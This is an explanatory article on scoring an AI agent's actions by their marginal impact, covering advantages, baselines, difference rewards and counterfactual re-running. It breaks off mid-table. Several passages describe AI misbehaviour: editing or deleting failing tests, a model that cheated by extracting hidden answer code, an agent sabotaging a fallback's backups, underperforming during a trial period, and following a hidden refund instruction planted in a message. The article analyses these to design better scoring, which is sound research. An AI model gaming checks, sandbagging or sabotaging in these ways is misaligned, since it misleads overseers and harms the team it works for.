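# Scoring an AI agent's actions by their marginal impact on outcomes

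## What it means to score an action by its marginal impact

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking many actions in sequence, such as reading files, running commands, calling other software and writing text. In most tasks it receives a single result at the end. Scoring by marginal impact divides up that result among the actions. An action's score is the expected outcome with the action minus the expected outcome with a stated alternative in its place. A whole agent in a team can be scored the same way. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, the difficulty of dividing a result among actions has been known as the credit assignment problem since Marvin Minsky described it in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret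 and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience.

The easiest way to score the actions in a run is to give each one the result of the whole run. A widely used training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does roughly this. The model attempts the same task several times, and the method subtracts the group's average result from each run's result. If two of four attempts succeed, every action in the two successful runs scores +0.5 and every action in the other two scores −0.5. Detours and mistakes that did not prevent success get the same +0.5 as the action that solved the problem, because, as *GraphHCA* (2026) points out, GRPO does not distinguish between the decisions within a run.

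Long runs make this worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, puts typical agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns. It cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). In a failed run of that length, one wrong tool call at turn 3 draws the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

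Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, counted how often a score shared by every step in a solution rewards wrong steps or penalizes correct ones. They sampled 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems from a small model, Qwen3-8B, and judged each reasoning step separately. In solutions with the right final answer, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong but still rewarded. In solutions with the wrong answer, 1,622 of 3,252 steps (49.9%) were correct but still penalized. Each solution was a single written response, produced without tools or a changing environment. The study also measured whether steps were correct, not whether they helped.

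### The terms and a worked example

A policy is the rule, here usually a language model, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trace is the recorded sequence of everything the agents in a run read, wrote and did. A decision point is a moment in the run when an agent chose one action and could have chosen another, and the history is the part of the trace available to that agent at that moment. The outcome is the measured result of the run as a number, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The counterfactual is what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at the same decision point.

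Marginal impact always needs a baseline, the alternative against which one compares the action. When the baseline is the average over the policy's own possible actions, the marginal impact has a name of its own, the advantage:

A = E[outcome | history, action] − E[outcome | history]

E[...] is the average outcome over many runs that continue from the decision point under the same policy. The action is fixed in the first term and sampled from the policy in the second, so the second term is the average of the possible actions' expected outcomes, weighted by each action's probability. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this formula for teams of language-model agents, where one action is a whole message.

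Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program. It could start by reproducing the bug, which means running the program until the failure appears. It could instead patch the code straight from the error message, or rewrite the whole module.

| First action | Probability under the policy | Chance of success afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the bug | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.21 |
| Patch from the error message | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.09 |
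| Rewrite the module | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.39 |

The average chance of success before the agent chooses is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.49, and each action's advantage is its chance of success minus 0.49. The three advantages add up to zero when each is weighted by the probability that the agent chooses that action, because the baseline is the average chance of success under the same weights.

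Patching from the error message succeeds four times in ten but still scores below zero, because this agent does better on average when left to choose. The score depends on the baseline. Compared with rewriting the module, patching has a marginal impact of +0.3. The score also depends on what the agent does next. In an example from Pignatelli and colleagues, picking up a key is worth nothing if the policy never goes on to open the door. Similarly, reproducing a bug is worth 0.7 only if the agent uses what it then sees.

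### Why one run does not reveal the scores

Suppose the agent reproduces the bug, carries on and succeeds. The trace contains one outcome, 1, but not the 0.7 or the 0.49, because both are averages over runs that did not take place. Even if the 0.49 were known, subtracting it from the outcome would give +0.51, more than twice the true advantage. A lucky run that began with a rewrite would also get +0.51, even though the rewrite's advantage is −0.39.

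Such runs are common. In the example, about 29% of successful runs began with one of the two actions that lower the chance of success (0.14 out of 0.49), and about 29% of failed runs began with the best action available (0.15 out of 0.51). A handful of runs is also too few to measure an action's advantage reliably. Reproducing the bug first has an advantage of 0.21, but the outcomes of runs that start this way have a standard deviation of about 0.46. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that later actions, changes in the environment and the length of the run also affect the result. Its training method gives less weight to a step's own score where such downstream randomness accounts for most of the variation.

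More runs help only if one records more than the rewards. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proves this with a small example. Two agents each output 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one system the reward is the first agent's output, and in the other it is the second agent's. The first agent therefore determines the reward in one system and has no effect on it in the other. But rewards of 0 and 1 are equally likely in both systems, so a score computed from the rewards alone has to give the first agent the same value in both.

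Logging the actions alongside the rewards is enough to tell those two systems apart, but Zhang constructs a case where such a log is not enough. A hidden fact, absent from the log, is true half the time. The agent takes action 1 when it is true and action 0 when it is false, and it always succeeds. Perhaps action 1 would have worked every time and action 0 works only when the fact is false, in which case action 1 is better by 0.5 on average. Or perhaps action 0 would have worked every time and action 1 works only when the fact is true, in which case action 1 is worse by 0.5. Both possibilities produce the same log, however long it grows, so text, actions and outcomes together may not show even whether an action helps or hurts. The formula for the advantage gives a causal effect only when no hidden fact like this one affects both the choice of action and the outcome, or when someone can restore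 the full situation and try the other action.

### Correctness, blame and luck

An action can be correct without affecting the outcome. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a reasoning step should be rewarded for progress, the change it makes in the chance of reaching a right answer. Restating the question, for example, produces a true statement but leaves a capable solver's chance of success unchanged. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small maze in which the first move alone determines whether the agent reaches the goal. After the right first move, every later move is optimal, but none contributes to success because any other move would have worked as well.

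Setlur and colleagues also separate the value of a step from the value of the position it starts from. In one of their examples, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a poor one. A search that keeps whichever position now looks best will keep the harmful step and discard the useful one. They accept that even a trivial or incorrect step can deserve credit if it leads the model to the answer. For example, a wrong guess about a bug can deserve credit if it makes the agent print the one variable needed to find the cause.

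Labels for the role of a step fall between the two ideas. In *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a language model reads solutions that reached the right answer and labels steps as useful, mechanical (correct but routine), reversions (needless backtracking) or errors, among other categories. These labels are finer than right and wrong, but the model assigns them by reading the solution, without testing what happens when a step is left out. This matters for mechanical steps. Deleting a routine calculation may ruin the answer, yet the step's advantage is close to zero because the policy would nearly always have carried it out.

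Blame depends not only on the difference an action made to the outcome, but also on what the agent ought to have done and what it could have known. If the outcome is "all tests pass", deleting the failing test has a large positive marginal impact, but the agent deserves blame for it. Patching from the error message scores −0.09 even if nothing the agent could read suggested that the message was misleading. Tsirtsis (2025), in *Strategic and counterfactual reasoning in AI-assisted decision making*, opens with an invented court case about a semi-autonomous car. The car's AI detects a pedestrian and suggests swerving, and the driver follows the suggestion milliseconds before the crash, saving the pedestrian and wrecking a shop. Part of the jury's job is to work out what would have happened without the swerve, but that doesn't settle who is responsible for the damage to the shop. Tsirtsis still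 uses counterfactuals in his own account, which models how outside observers assign responsibility by simulating alternatives, and he tests the model against people's judgements.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, start with marginal contribution as one possible blame score. An agent's blame is the improvement the team could have had if that agent alone had acted as well as possible. The score treats equal agents equally, but the agents' total blame can exceed the improvement the whole team could have made. They also require that an agent not receive more blame merely because the investigator is unsure what its policy was, a requirement with no counterpart in ordinary training. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist's maxim that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for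 one innocent to suffer.

The same arithmetic can include luck. If two people buy lottery tickets and only one wins, their choices of numbers were still equally good. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) starts from this example and shows that the outcome of a run exactly equals the average outcome from the starting point, plus the advantages of all the agent's actions, plus the effects of chance events in the environment. For a successful run that began by reproducing the bug, 1 = 0.49 + 0.21 + 0.30, where 0.21 is the advantage of that first action and 0.30 comes from later actions and chance. For a successful run that began with a rewrite, 1 = 0.49 − 0.39 + 0.90. Either the second agent's later actions or good luck made up for the rewrite, but we can't tell which from the final result.

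People understandably reward outcomes anyway. *The fair reward problem* (2019), an essay on success in general, notes that outcomes are easy to observe, whereas judging the quality of a process is slow, costly and prone to error. Its modest remedies are to adjust results for risk and to pool separate instances of the same process, for example as a percentage of successes.

### What the scores are for

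Training makes actions with positive advantages more probable and actions with negative advantages less probable, and the size of the advantage determines the size of the change. The bug-fixing agent would learn to reproduce bugs more often, which would raise its average. Once it reproduces every bug first, the average is 0.7 and the advantage of doing so is zero. Training then has nothing left to correct, but a payment based on the advantage would also be zero, even though the habit is as valuable as before.

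Fault-finding starts from a failed run and looks for the action that caused the failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step, re-runs everything after it and checks whether the run then succeeds. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, explains why reading the trace can mislead. In one example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund is the harmful act, but it follows automatically from the decision one step earlier, so the decision is what needs fixing. The same search can also be used in training. In *My FAULT* (2026), a separate language model marks the earliest step in each failed run whose correction would most likely have led to success. GiGPO, an existing training method, usually put its heaviest penalty several steps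 later.

How much an agent, an adviser or a supplier added matters financially when their pay depends on it. For forecasts, an established tool is the proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their true beliefs.

In budgeting, the score measures whether an action was worth its cost. *Learning What to Skip* (2026) runs a workflow in full, then again with one component removed at a time, and records the change in reward, cost and delay. It uses these records to train a controller that decides, during later runs, which components to leave out. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes the same kind of with-and-without comparison for single events in a trace. The baseline in budgeting is leaving the action out, whereas in training it is the agent's usual behaviour, so the same action can correctly receive a different score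 in each.

### Where the idea came from

The subtraction is older than language models. Economists and game theorists used it to divide the costs and gains of joint projects, and their work produced concepts such as the Shapley value, which is a member's marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the team could be assembled. Triantafyllou and colleagues take their blame scores from this literature. Researchers on multi-agent learning faced a similar problem when several machines shared one reward. By 2001, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer were working with difference rewards, which compare the team's result with what it would have been if one agent had acted differently.

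Researchers who train language models took up the question in earnest only recently. Zhang counts 56 methods whose main purpose is assigning credit in a survey covering January 2024 to July 2026, 31 of them for agents or for agents and reasoning together. Chen and colleagues argue that the field carried over a restriction that doesn't always apply to language models. In a physical environment, going back to a decision point means resetting the world, which is difficult or impossible, so researchers trained models to predict what a different action would have led to. When a team of agents communicates only through recorded text, researchers can restore the trace up to the decision point, substitute a different message and let the run finish.

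## Choosing the outcome and the alternative to compare with

Measuring an action's marginal impact requires choosing which number to use as the outcome and which alternative to compare the action with. Changing either choice can turn a positive score negative, even when the agent behaves the same way.

### What the outcome includes

The outcome in the bug-fixing example depends on what counts as "fixed". The tests may pass today, but users may still report the same bug next month if the patch only hid the symptom. Waiting a month makes the score more accurate, but it delays every score and lets unrelated changes to the program affect the result.

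Whoever defines the outcome also has to decide how much weight to give later consequences. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) give the example of a person whose outcome is a lifetime of rewards, with later ones steeply discounted. That person may be right to live extravagantly now and be worse off later. An agent scored as soon as the tests pass has a similar reason to leave messy code for someone else to clean up.

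The time and other resources an action uses have to be in the same units as success before a team can subtract them. Suppose reproducing the bug requires a slow rebuild of the whole program, and the team values that time at 0.35 of a fixed bug. The net expected outcome of reproducing then falls from 0.7 to 0.35, and the agent's average falls from 0.49 to 0.315. Patching from the error message becomes the best first action, and its score rises from −0.09 to +0.085.

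A side effect that the outcome measure leaves out doesn't affect any score. Wolpert and Tumer note that even an agent whose own reward rises only when the team's outcome rises can do unlimited damage to what other agents are pursuing. If a bug fix slows down another team's service, the outcome measure has to include that slowdown.

### Runs in which the agent cheated

The nonprofit METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had to choose how to count cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden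 source code that showed the expected answer.

METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes raises the estimate to over 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, but the interval widens to 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks have no data left. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

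The same decision affects the score of a single action. Suppose the agent can, later in the bug-fixing run, edit the failing test so that it always passes. It does this 25% of the time and otherwise keeps working on a real fix, which succeeds 60% of the time.

| How a run with an edited test counts | Average outcome | Score for editing the test | Score for working on a real fix |
|---|---|---|---|
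| Success | 0.70 | +0.30 | −0.10 |
| Failure | 0.45 | −0.45 | +0.15 |
| Discarded | 0.60 | none | 0 |

Counting edited runs as successes trains the agent to edit tests, and counting them as failures trains it to stop. Discarding them doesn't change how often the agent edits tests, because the honest runs score zero on average and the edited runs get no score. Counting edits as failures works only if the evaluator catches enough of them. If it misses more than 60%, editing again scores above zero.

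### Five baselines for the same action

The agent's first action, patching from the error message, leads to success four times in ten. Suppose the team's standing rule for such bugs is to undo the most recent change to the program, which works three times in ten. Suppose also that a second agent was free to take the job and would have succeeded six times in ten. The first action then has at least five defensible scores.

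| Baseline | Chance of success | Score for patching | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | +0.40 | Did the action achieve anything? |
| Fixed default (undo the last change) | 0.3 | +0.10 | Was it better than following the rule? |
| The policy's average | 0.49 | −0.09 | Was it better than what this agent usually does here? |
| The second agent | 0.6 | −0.20 | Was it better than giving the job to someone else? |
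| Best other action (reproduce the bug) | 0.7 | −0.30 | How far did it fall short of the best option? |

Both numbers are correct. An operator needs the +0.10 to decide whether the agent may depart from the standing rule, and the −0.09 to decide which of the agent's habits to strengthen.

If the baseline is doing nothing, the chance of the outcome is zero here only because nobody else steps in. In a team, another agent might notice the gap and fill it. A fixed default is easy to use once it has been chosen, but a weak one makes almost any action look good, and Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that choosing a default is hard in many applications.

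The best alternative is even harder to identify. A language model could write countless messages, so in practice "best" means the best of the few somebody tried. Choosing the one with the highest estimated value also exaggerates that value when the estimates are noisy. If four alternatives each have a true success rate of 50% and each gets four trial runs, the highest observed success rate will average about 75%.

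For decisions about hiring and payment, the relevant comparison is usually with the agent or person who would otherwise have done the work. The bug-fixing agent succeeds 49% of the time, but giving it the job instead of the second agent has a marginal impact of −0.11. If the second agent costs more to use, and the extra cost is worth 0.15 of a fixed bug, the marginal impact becomes +0.04.

In training, the sign of a score matters less than it seems. Policy-gradient methods change each action's probability in proportion to its score, and the baseline can be anything that does not depend on the agent's own action (*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) explains that the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, so adding the same amount to every score does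 not change any probability on average.

When the standing rule is the baseline, a run that patches from the error message scores +0.10, which makes patching slightly more probable. But runs that reproduce the bug score +0.40 and occur more often, and each of them makes patching less probable. On average, patching becomes less probable by the same amount as under the baseline that scores it −0.09. A badly chosen baseline therefore makes training noisier without changing its average direction. With payments, the sign matters because the agent earns money for patching under the first baseline and owes money under the second.

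### Difference rewards

When several agents share one outcome, a natural baseline for each agent is the same situation without it. The difference reward that Wolpert and Tumer developed for agent i is

D = G(z) − G(z without i)

where z stands for what all the agents did and G(z) is the outcome for the whole team. They called it the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film, because it resembles asking how the world would have gone if the agent had never existed. "Without i" can also mean putting a fixed default action in place of the agent's own.

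The second term of D is the same whatever agent i does, so if agent i changes its action while the others keep theirs, D and G change by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer call a system factored when any change that improves one agent's reward also improves G, provided everything outside that agent's influence stays the same.

A beach problem in *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé, 2017) illustrates the effect. One hundred agents choose among six sections of a beach, and a section with x agents on it has a value of x·e^(−x/6). That value peaks at six agents and falls towards zero as more agents join. The best total, 11.04, comes from putting six agents on each of five sections and the remaining 70 on the last one.

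Suppose one of the 70 agents moves to a section that already has six. If its reward is the value of its own section, the reward rises from 0.0006 to 2.18, so the agent gains by moving. But the move lowers the total by 0.027. The agent's difference reward falls by the same amount, from about −0.0001 to −0.0275, so with this reward it stays where it is. In the experiments, difference rewards led to better totals than rewarding each agent with the value of its own section or with the shared total. They also leave 70 agents on a nearly worthless section of beach, because the chosen outcome is a sum and has no term for fairness.

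Rewarding every agent with the shared total is also factored, since each agent's reward is G itself, but the other agents' contributions make that reward noisy. If 100 agents each add an independent amount with the same spread, one agent's contribution accounts for 1% of the variance in G but all of the variance in its D. In some problems, no score can both filter out the other agents completely and stay aligned with the outcome. In an example from Wolpert and Tumer, the outcome is the product of two agents' numbers. Raising one number increases the outcome if the other is positive and decreases it if the other is negative, so a score based on one number alone would sometimes reward an agent for making the outcome worse.

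The argument for D fails when the agent can affect the second term. Suppose an investigator locates a bug and a programmer writes the fix. An evaluator deletes the investigator's message from the finished transcript but leaves the fix in place. The tests pass with or without the message, so D is 0. If the investigator had named the wrong file, the tests would have failed both ways and D would again have been 0. The fix already reflects what the investigator wrote, so subtracting an outcome that includes the fix removes the contribution that D should measure.

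Wolpert and Tumer deal with this by removing everything the agent's action affected, which they call its effect set. The fix is then removed along with the message, so D is 1 for the right file and 0 for the wrong one. They stress that the removal is fictional and doesn't involve working out how the rest of the system would have developed without the agent. It therefore takes little computation, and it keeps D aligned with G. But D no longer measures the marginal impact of having the investigator. If a programmer working alone would have found the bug three times in ten, the investigator's correct message added 0.7 rather than 1.

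Alignment also holds only when one agent changes at a time. Two agents might succeed 60% of the time when both use an old file format, 90% when both use a new one, and never when their formats differ. If both start with the old format, either would lose 0.6 in expected reward by switching alone, so difference rewards keep both on the old format. Wolpert and Tumer prove that when no agent in a factored system can improve its own reward by changing alone, G is at a local maximum, which may be well below the team's best possible result.

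### Averaging over the agent's own actions

Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility avoids the need for a default action. It subtracts the average outcome over the agent's own possible actions, keeping the other agents' actions as they were:

AU = G(z) − Σ p(a) · G(z with action a in place of i's action)

Here p(a) is the probability of action a, and the sum runs over all of agent i's possible actions. If the probabilities come from the agent's policy, this is the advantage, except that the other agents' actions stay fixed instead of varying from run to run.

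Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, tested the aristocrat utility on a problem with 100 faulty measuring devices. One agent per device decided whether to include it, and the aim was to bring the average error of the included devices as close to zero as possible. Agents rewarded with the aristocrat utility did best, followed by a simple search procedure. Agents rewarded with the shared outcome had difficulty learning and did worst. The aristocrat utility's advantage over search grew with the number of devices, reaching a factor of twenty with 1,000 devices. The runs were short, the learning method was very simple, and each agent had only two actions to average over.

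The average rises as the agent learns, so the score of an unchanged action falls. Once the bug-fixing agent reproduces the bug 90% of the time, with the other two actions in their old proportions, patching scores −0.26 instead of −0.09, though it works as often as before. A learning method that stores a value for each action would mix old and new scores that are not comparable. Foerster and colleagues explain that earlier work mostly used default actions for this reason. Their own method uses policy gradients, where the baseline does not affect the average update, so a changing average does no harm. They use a learned model, called a critic, to predict the outcomes of the actions the agent did not take.

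The timing of the subtraction still matters. Castellini and colleagues calculate the aristocrat utility of the immediate reward (the reward minus its average over the agent's possible actions) at every step, then add up the results from the current step to the end of the run. Their proof that this leaves the average update unchanged treats all the subtracted averages as independent of the current action. That is true for the current step, but later averages depend on the situations the agent meets, which the current action can change. Suppose the first move leads either to a room where every action earns 1 or to a room where every action earns 0. In both rooms the reward minus the average is 0, so the first move scores 0 even though it decided the whole result. Applying the subtraction once, to the expected final outcome, avoids the problem.

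### Deleting a message or replacing it

It is easy to delete a language-model agent's message and see how the team does without it. This measures the value of the agent's presence, which can differ a lot from the quality of the message.

Suppose a team of agents succeeds 60% of the time. On one task, its planner writes a slightly poor plan that lowers the chance of success to 55%. The plan scores −0.05 compared with the planner's usual plans. Compared with deleting the plan, it scores +0.05, because the other agents would succeed 50% of the time without one. On another task, the agent that writes the final answer does a slightly poor job, which also lowers the chance to 55%. Compared with deleting that agent's message, it scores +0.55, because the team can't succeed without an answer. Comparing with deletion therefore gives the second message eleven times the score of the first, although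 both were equally far below the usual standard.

Chen and colleagues put a limit on the gap between the two kinds of comparison. They take the team's average outcome with the messages an agent normally writes and subtract its outcome with an empty message, and they call the result the ablation bias. In the example it is 0.1 for the planner and 0.6 for the agent that writes the answer. For any later agent that reads the message,

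|bias| ≤ osc(V) × TV

V is the expected outcome given what the later agent reads, and osc(V) is the difference between its highest and lowest possible values. TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of what the later agent reads in the two cases. It is 0 if the agent would read the same texts with the same probabilities in both cases, and 1 if no text could occur in both.

In many teams, each message goes word for word into the next agent's prompt. The total variation distance (TV) is then at least 1 minus the probability that the agent would have written an empty message anyway. Since that almost never happens, TV is close to 1, and the bias can be nearly as large as osc(V), the gap between the highest and lowest values of V. More runs don't reduce the bias, because it is a difference between two true averages, not a sampling error. The bias shifts the scores of all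 alternative messages at a given decision point by the same amount, so deletion still ranks one agent's possible messages correctly. Using deletion to compare different agents or decision points is misleading.

To measure the bias in practice, Chen and colleagues deleted the opening message of a three-agent team on 150 mathematics problems. They examined 52 problems where the choice of message had an above-median influence on the final answer and different messages led to different success rates. The bias on these problems averaged +0.02, but its average absolute value was 0.20. Some of that 0.20 must be sampling noise, since the comparison for each problem used only 16 runs with a message present. Using a fixed placeholder instead of an empty message made no detectable difference.

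Comparing outcomes with and without the planner is the right way to decide whether to keep paying for it. For judging the planner's messages or training it to write better ones, the alternative should be another message it could have written.

### When the agent can lower its own baseline

Suppose an agent's score is its own chance of success, 0.7, minus that of a fallback system that would take over if the agent stopped, 0.3, which gives 0.4. Early in the run, the agent could delete the notes and backups that the fallback relies on. This would waste some time and lower the agent's own chance to 0.65, but the fallback's chance would drop to 0.1. The agent's score would rise to 0.55, while the team would be worse off whether the agent continued or stopped. Training on such a score would reinforce any habit with the same effect, such as leaving work undocumented or using up a shared budget,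 even if the agent did not intend that effect.

A baseline taken from the agent's own record has a similar weakness. If an evaluator measures the agent's average performance during a trial period and later rewards improvement over it, the agent can earn more reward later by doing badly during the trial.

Wolpert and Tumer prove which rewards are safe in this respect. A system is factored if and only if each agent's reward rises with G and otherwise depends only on things the agent cannot affect. In the fallback example, the evaluator can save a copy of the whole system before the agent's first action and run the fallback from that copy. The baseline then stays at 0.3, and sabotage lowers the agent's reward from 0.4 to 0.35.

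That copy can't be used to score a single action late in the run, because the comparison has to start from the situation the agent has created by then. The evaluator can still score each action only on its own effect on the final outcome. An early act of sabotage then scores −0.05 for the harm it does to the team and gets no credit from later comparisons with a weakened fallback.

An action compared with the average of a group of samples can raise its own baseline if the average includes it. Chen and colleagues' method for teams of language models therefore leaves each message out of the average it is compared with. In a group of four, including the message would shrink every score by a quarter.

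A baseline that the agent cannot influence may still go out of date. If the fallback's success rate rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and the evaluator keeps using the old figure, an agent that succeeds half the time still earns 0.2 per task, even though the fallback would now do better. The evaluator therefore has to remeasure the fallback periodically, on tasks and data that the agent could not have altered.

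## Measuring the difference by re-running from the decision point

Chen and colleagues developed C3, short for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation, for teams of language-model agents. The method tries out alternative actions instead of predicting where they would lead. A continuation is one run from a decision point to the end, with a chosen action inserted at the start.

### The procedure

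At each decision point, C3 does the following:

1. Restore the trace up to the decision point, so that the agent reads exactly what it read in the original run.
2. Sample n alternative actions from the agent's own policy.
3. Insert one alternative, let the rest of the team finish the task under the same policy, and record the outcome.
4. Repeat this c times for every alternative and average each one's outcomes.
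5. From each average, subtract the mean of the other alternatives' averages.

Written as a formula, the score of alternative j is

Â(j) = Q̂(j) − (1/(n − 1)) · Σ Q̂(k), summed over all k other than j

where Q̂(j) is the average outcome of the continuations that start with alternative j. If some alternatives get more continuations than others, C3 gives them more weight in the mean.

Suppose the policy of the bug-fixing agent produces four first actions, two of which happen to be the same, and each gets four continuations.

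| Sampled action | Successes out of 4 | Mean of the others | Score | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the bug | 3 | 0.33 | +0.42 | +0.21 |
| Reproduce the bug | 2 | 0.42 | +0.08 | +0.21 |
| Patch from the error message | 2 | 0.42 | +0.08 | −0.09 |
| Rewrite the module | 0 | 0.58 | −0.58 | −0.39 |

Rewriting gets the lowest score, as it should. But patching gets a positive score even though its advantage is negative, and the same action gets two very different scores. Errors of this size are normal with so few continuations.

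Chen and colleagues prove that the errors average out to zero. The average outcome of an alternative's continuations is correct in expectation because the continuations are ordinary runs of the policy. The other alternatives are independent samples from that policy, so their mean outcome is, on average, the policy's expected outcome of 0.49. The proof also requires the evaluator to fix the number of continuations in advance. If an evaluator stopped as soon as an alternative succeeded, and gave up after two tries, an action that works half the time would score 0.625 on average instead of 0.5.

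Changing one action and keeping the rest of the recorded run can give misleading results, even though it takes less computation than re-running. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) shows this for runs that switch to a different language model partway through. After an early switch, the next action differed from the recorded one in 74% to 77% of the new runs. Some of that is ordinary randomness, since the next action also differed in 6% to 35% of control runs without a switch. An evaluator that kept using the recorded run would have judged 92% to 97% of the later decisions in situations that never occurred in the new runs.

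### When the trace is the whole state

Restoring the recorded text is enough only if the trace is the whole state, meaning that the rest of the run has the same probabilities as it would after restoring the complete original situation. This is true by design in the workflows that Chen and colleagues tested, because the software assembles each agent's prompt from the task, the earlier messages and fixed templates, all of which are in the trace.

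For other systems, Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- Recorded state is in the trace and comes back when someone restores it. It has to include what the tools returned, what the agents' memory contained and which agent acted next.
- Resampled state is random, and the re-run draws it again with the same probabilities. For example, a test that fails at random one time in ten can fail at random again. This makes the scores noisier but doesn't bias them.
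- Hidden state affects the rest of the run but is neither recorded nor drawn again. An example is a database that the agent changed after the decision point and that nobody reset.

No guarantee applies when a system has hidden state. Chen and colleagues recommend assuming a system has hidden state unless someone can show otherwise. To avoid hidden state, a team has to log the inputs, outputs, versions and side effects of every tool call, and record memory and routing decisions in the trace.

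Zhang proves a similar result for single agents. The average difference between re-runs is an unbiased estimate of the effect if both actions are possible in the restored situation, every re-run starts from it, and the same policy, time limit and scoring apply afterwards. If the situation isn't restored, it may be impossible to determine even the sign of the effect. In the earlier example of the hidden fact, action 1 could be better or worse by 0.5.

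One re-run is enough to tell those two possibilities apart if it also restores the hidden fact. Suppose the fact was true and the agent chose action 1. The re-run restores that situation and inserts action 0, which fails if action 1 is the better action and succeeds if action 0 is better. Restoring only the text can give a wrong answer. If action 1 is better but the re-run uses a new machine where the fact is always false, both actions succeed, and action 1 scores 0 instead of +0.5.

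A language model also has an internal state, made up of intermediate calculations it stores about the text so far as it writes. Most researchers feed the text back in and let the model redo these calculations instead of saving them. But computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations, and this can change which of two nearly tied words the model chooses.

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on three small models solving school mathematics problems. He replaced single tokens at points where the model's top two choices were close, and compared the average outcomes with and without the replacement. He did this twice from the stored calculations and once by feeding the text back in. The two runs from stored calculations used identical random seeds, but whether a token's score was positive, negative or zero still differed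 between them in 9% to 23% of cases. Feeding the text back in raised that rate by 14 to 28 percentage points.

Most of these disagreements were between zero and a small positive or negative score, and they showed no detectable bias in either direction. Averages over many decisions are therefore largely reliable, and most uses in training depend on such averages. Picking out a few critical tokens is less reliable. In the main experiment, the tokens chosen by the two methods overlapped by 68%, compared with 84% for two runs from stored calculations. Software that always groups the calculations in the same way removed the differences completely. Shah also found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed repeated its actions exactly.

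### How many continuations a score needs

The noise in a C3 score follows from a short calculation. Let σ² be the variance of the outcome once the action is fixed, and assume that it is the same for every alternative. The average of c continuations has variance σ²/c. The mean of the other alternatives is an average over (n − 1)c continuations, so its variance is σ²/((n − 1)c). The two averages use separate continuations, so their variances add up:

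Var = σ²/c + σ²/((n − 1)c) = σ²n/(c(n − 1)) = σ²n²/(B(n − 1))

Here B = nc is the total number of continuations at the decision point.

For an outcome of 0 or 1, σ² is at most 0.25, which occurs when the chance of success is 50%. With four alternatives and four continuations each, the variance is 0.25 × 16/(16 × 3) = 0.083, and the standard deviation is 0.29, which is larger than the +0.21 effect of reproducing the bug that the score should detect. If the errors are roughly normal, the score will be negative nearly one time in four. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.105, half the size of the effect, takes about 30 continuations for each alternative, or 120 in total.

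The formula treats the sampled alternatives as fixed, but the estimate also varies with which alternatives the policy happens to produce. In the bug-fixing example, the mean of three other alternatives varies with a standard deviation of about 0.135, however many continuations each one gets. With 30 continuations each, the total standard deviation is therefore about 0.17 rather than 0.105. This extra noise doesn't change the ranking of the alternatives at one decision point, which depends only on their own averages.

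For a fixed budget, the formula gives the lowest noise with two alternatives, but then the baseline is a single sampled action, which may be unusually good or bad. With 16 continuations and both sources of noise included, the standard deviation in the example is about 0.34 with two alternatives, 0.32 with four and 0.39 with eight.

The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. Longer workflows are harder to score partly because more decision points share the budget. If eight continuations are spread over five decision points, each point gets fewer than two on average, so there is often nothing to compare. Chen and colleagues checked the formula on six workflows with 2 to 10 decision points, using the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. The measured variance was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted variance.

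Even predictable noise is a problem if the alternatives hardly differ. Chen and colleagues measured this at the first decision point of each workflow, using four alternatives and four continuations of each. To test reliability, they split the continuations in half and calculated the rank correlation between the two halves' orderings of the alternatives. The correlation is 1 if the orderings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

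| Workflow | Variance of the alternatives' true values | Noise variance of a four-continuation average | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
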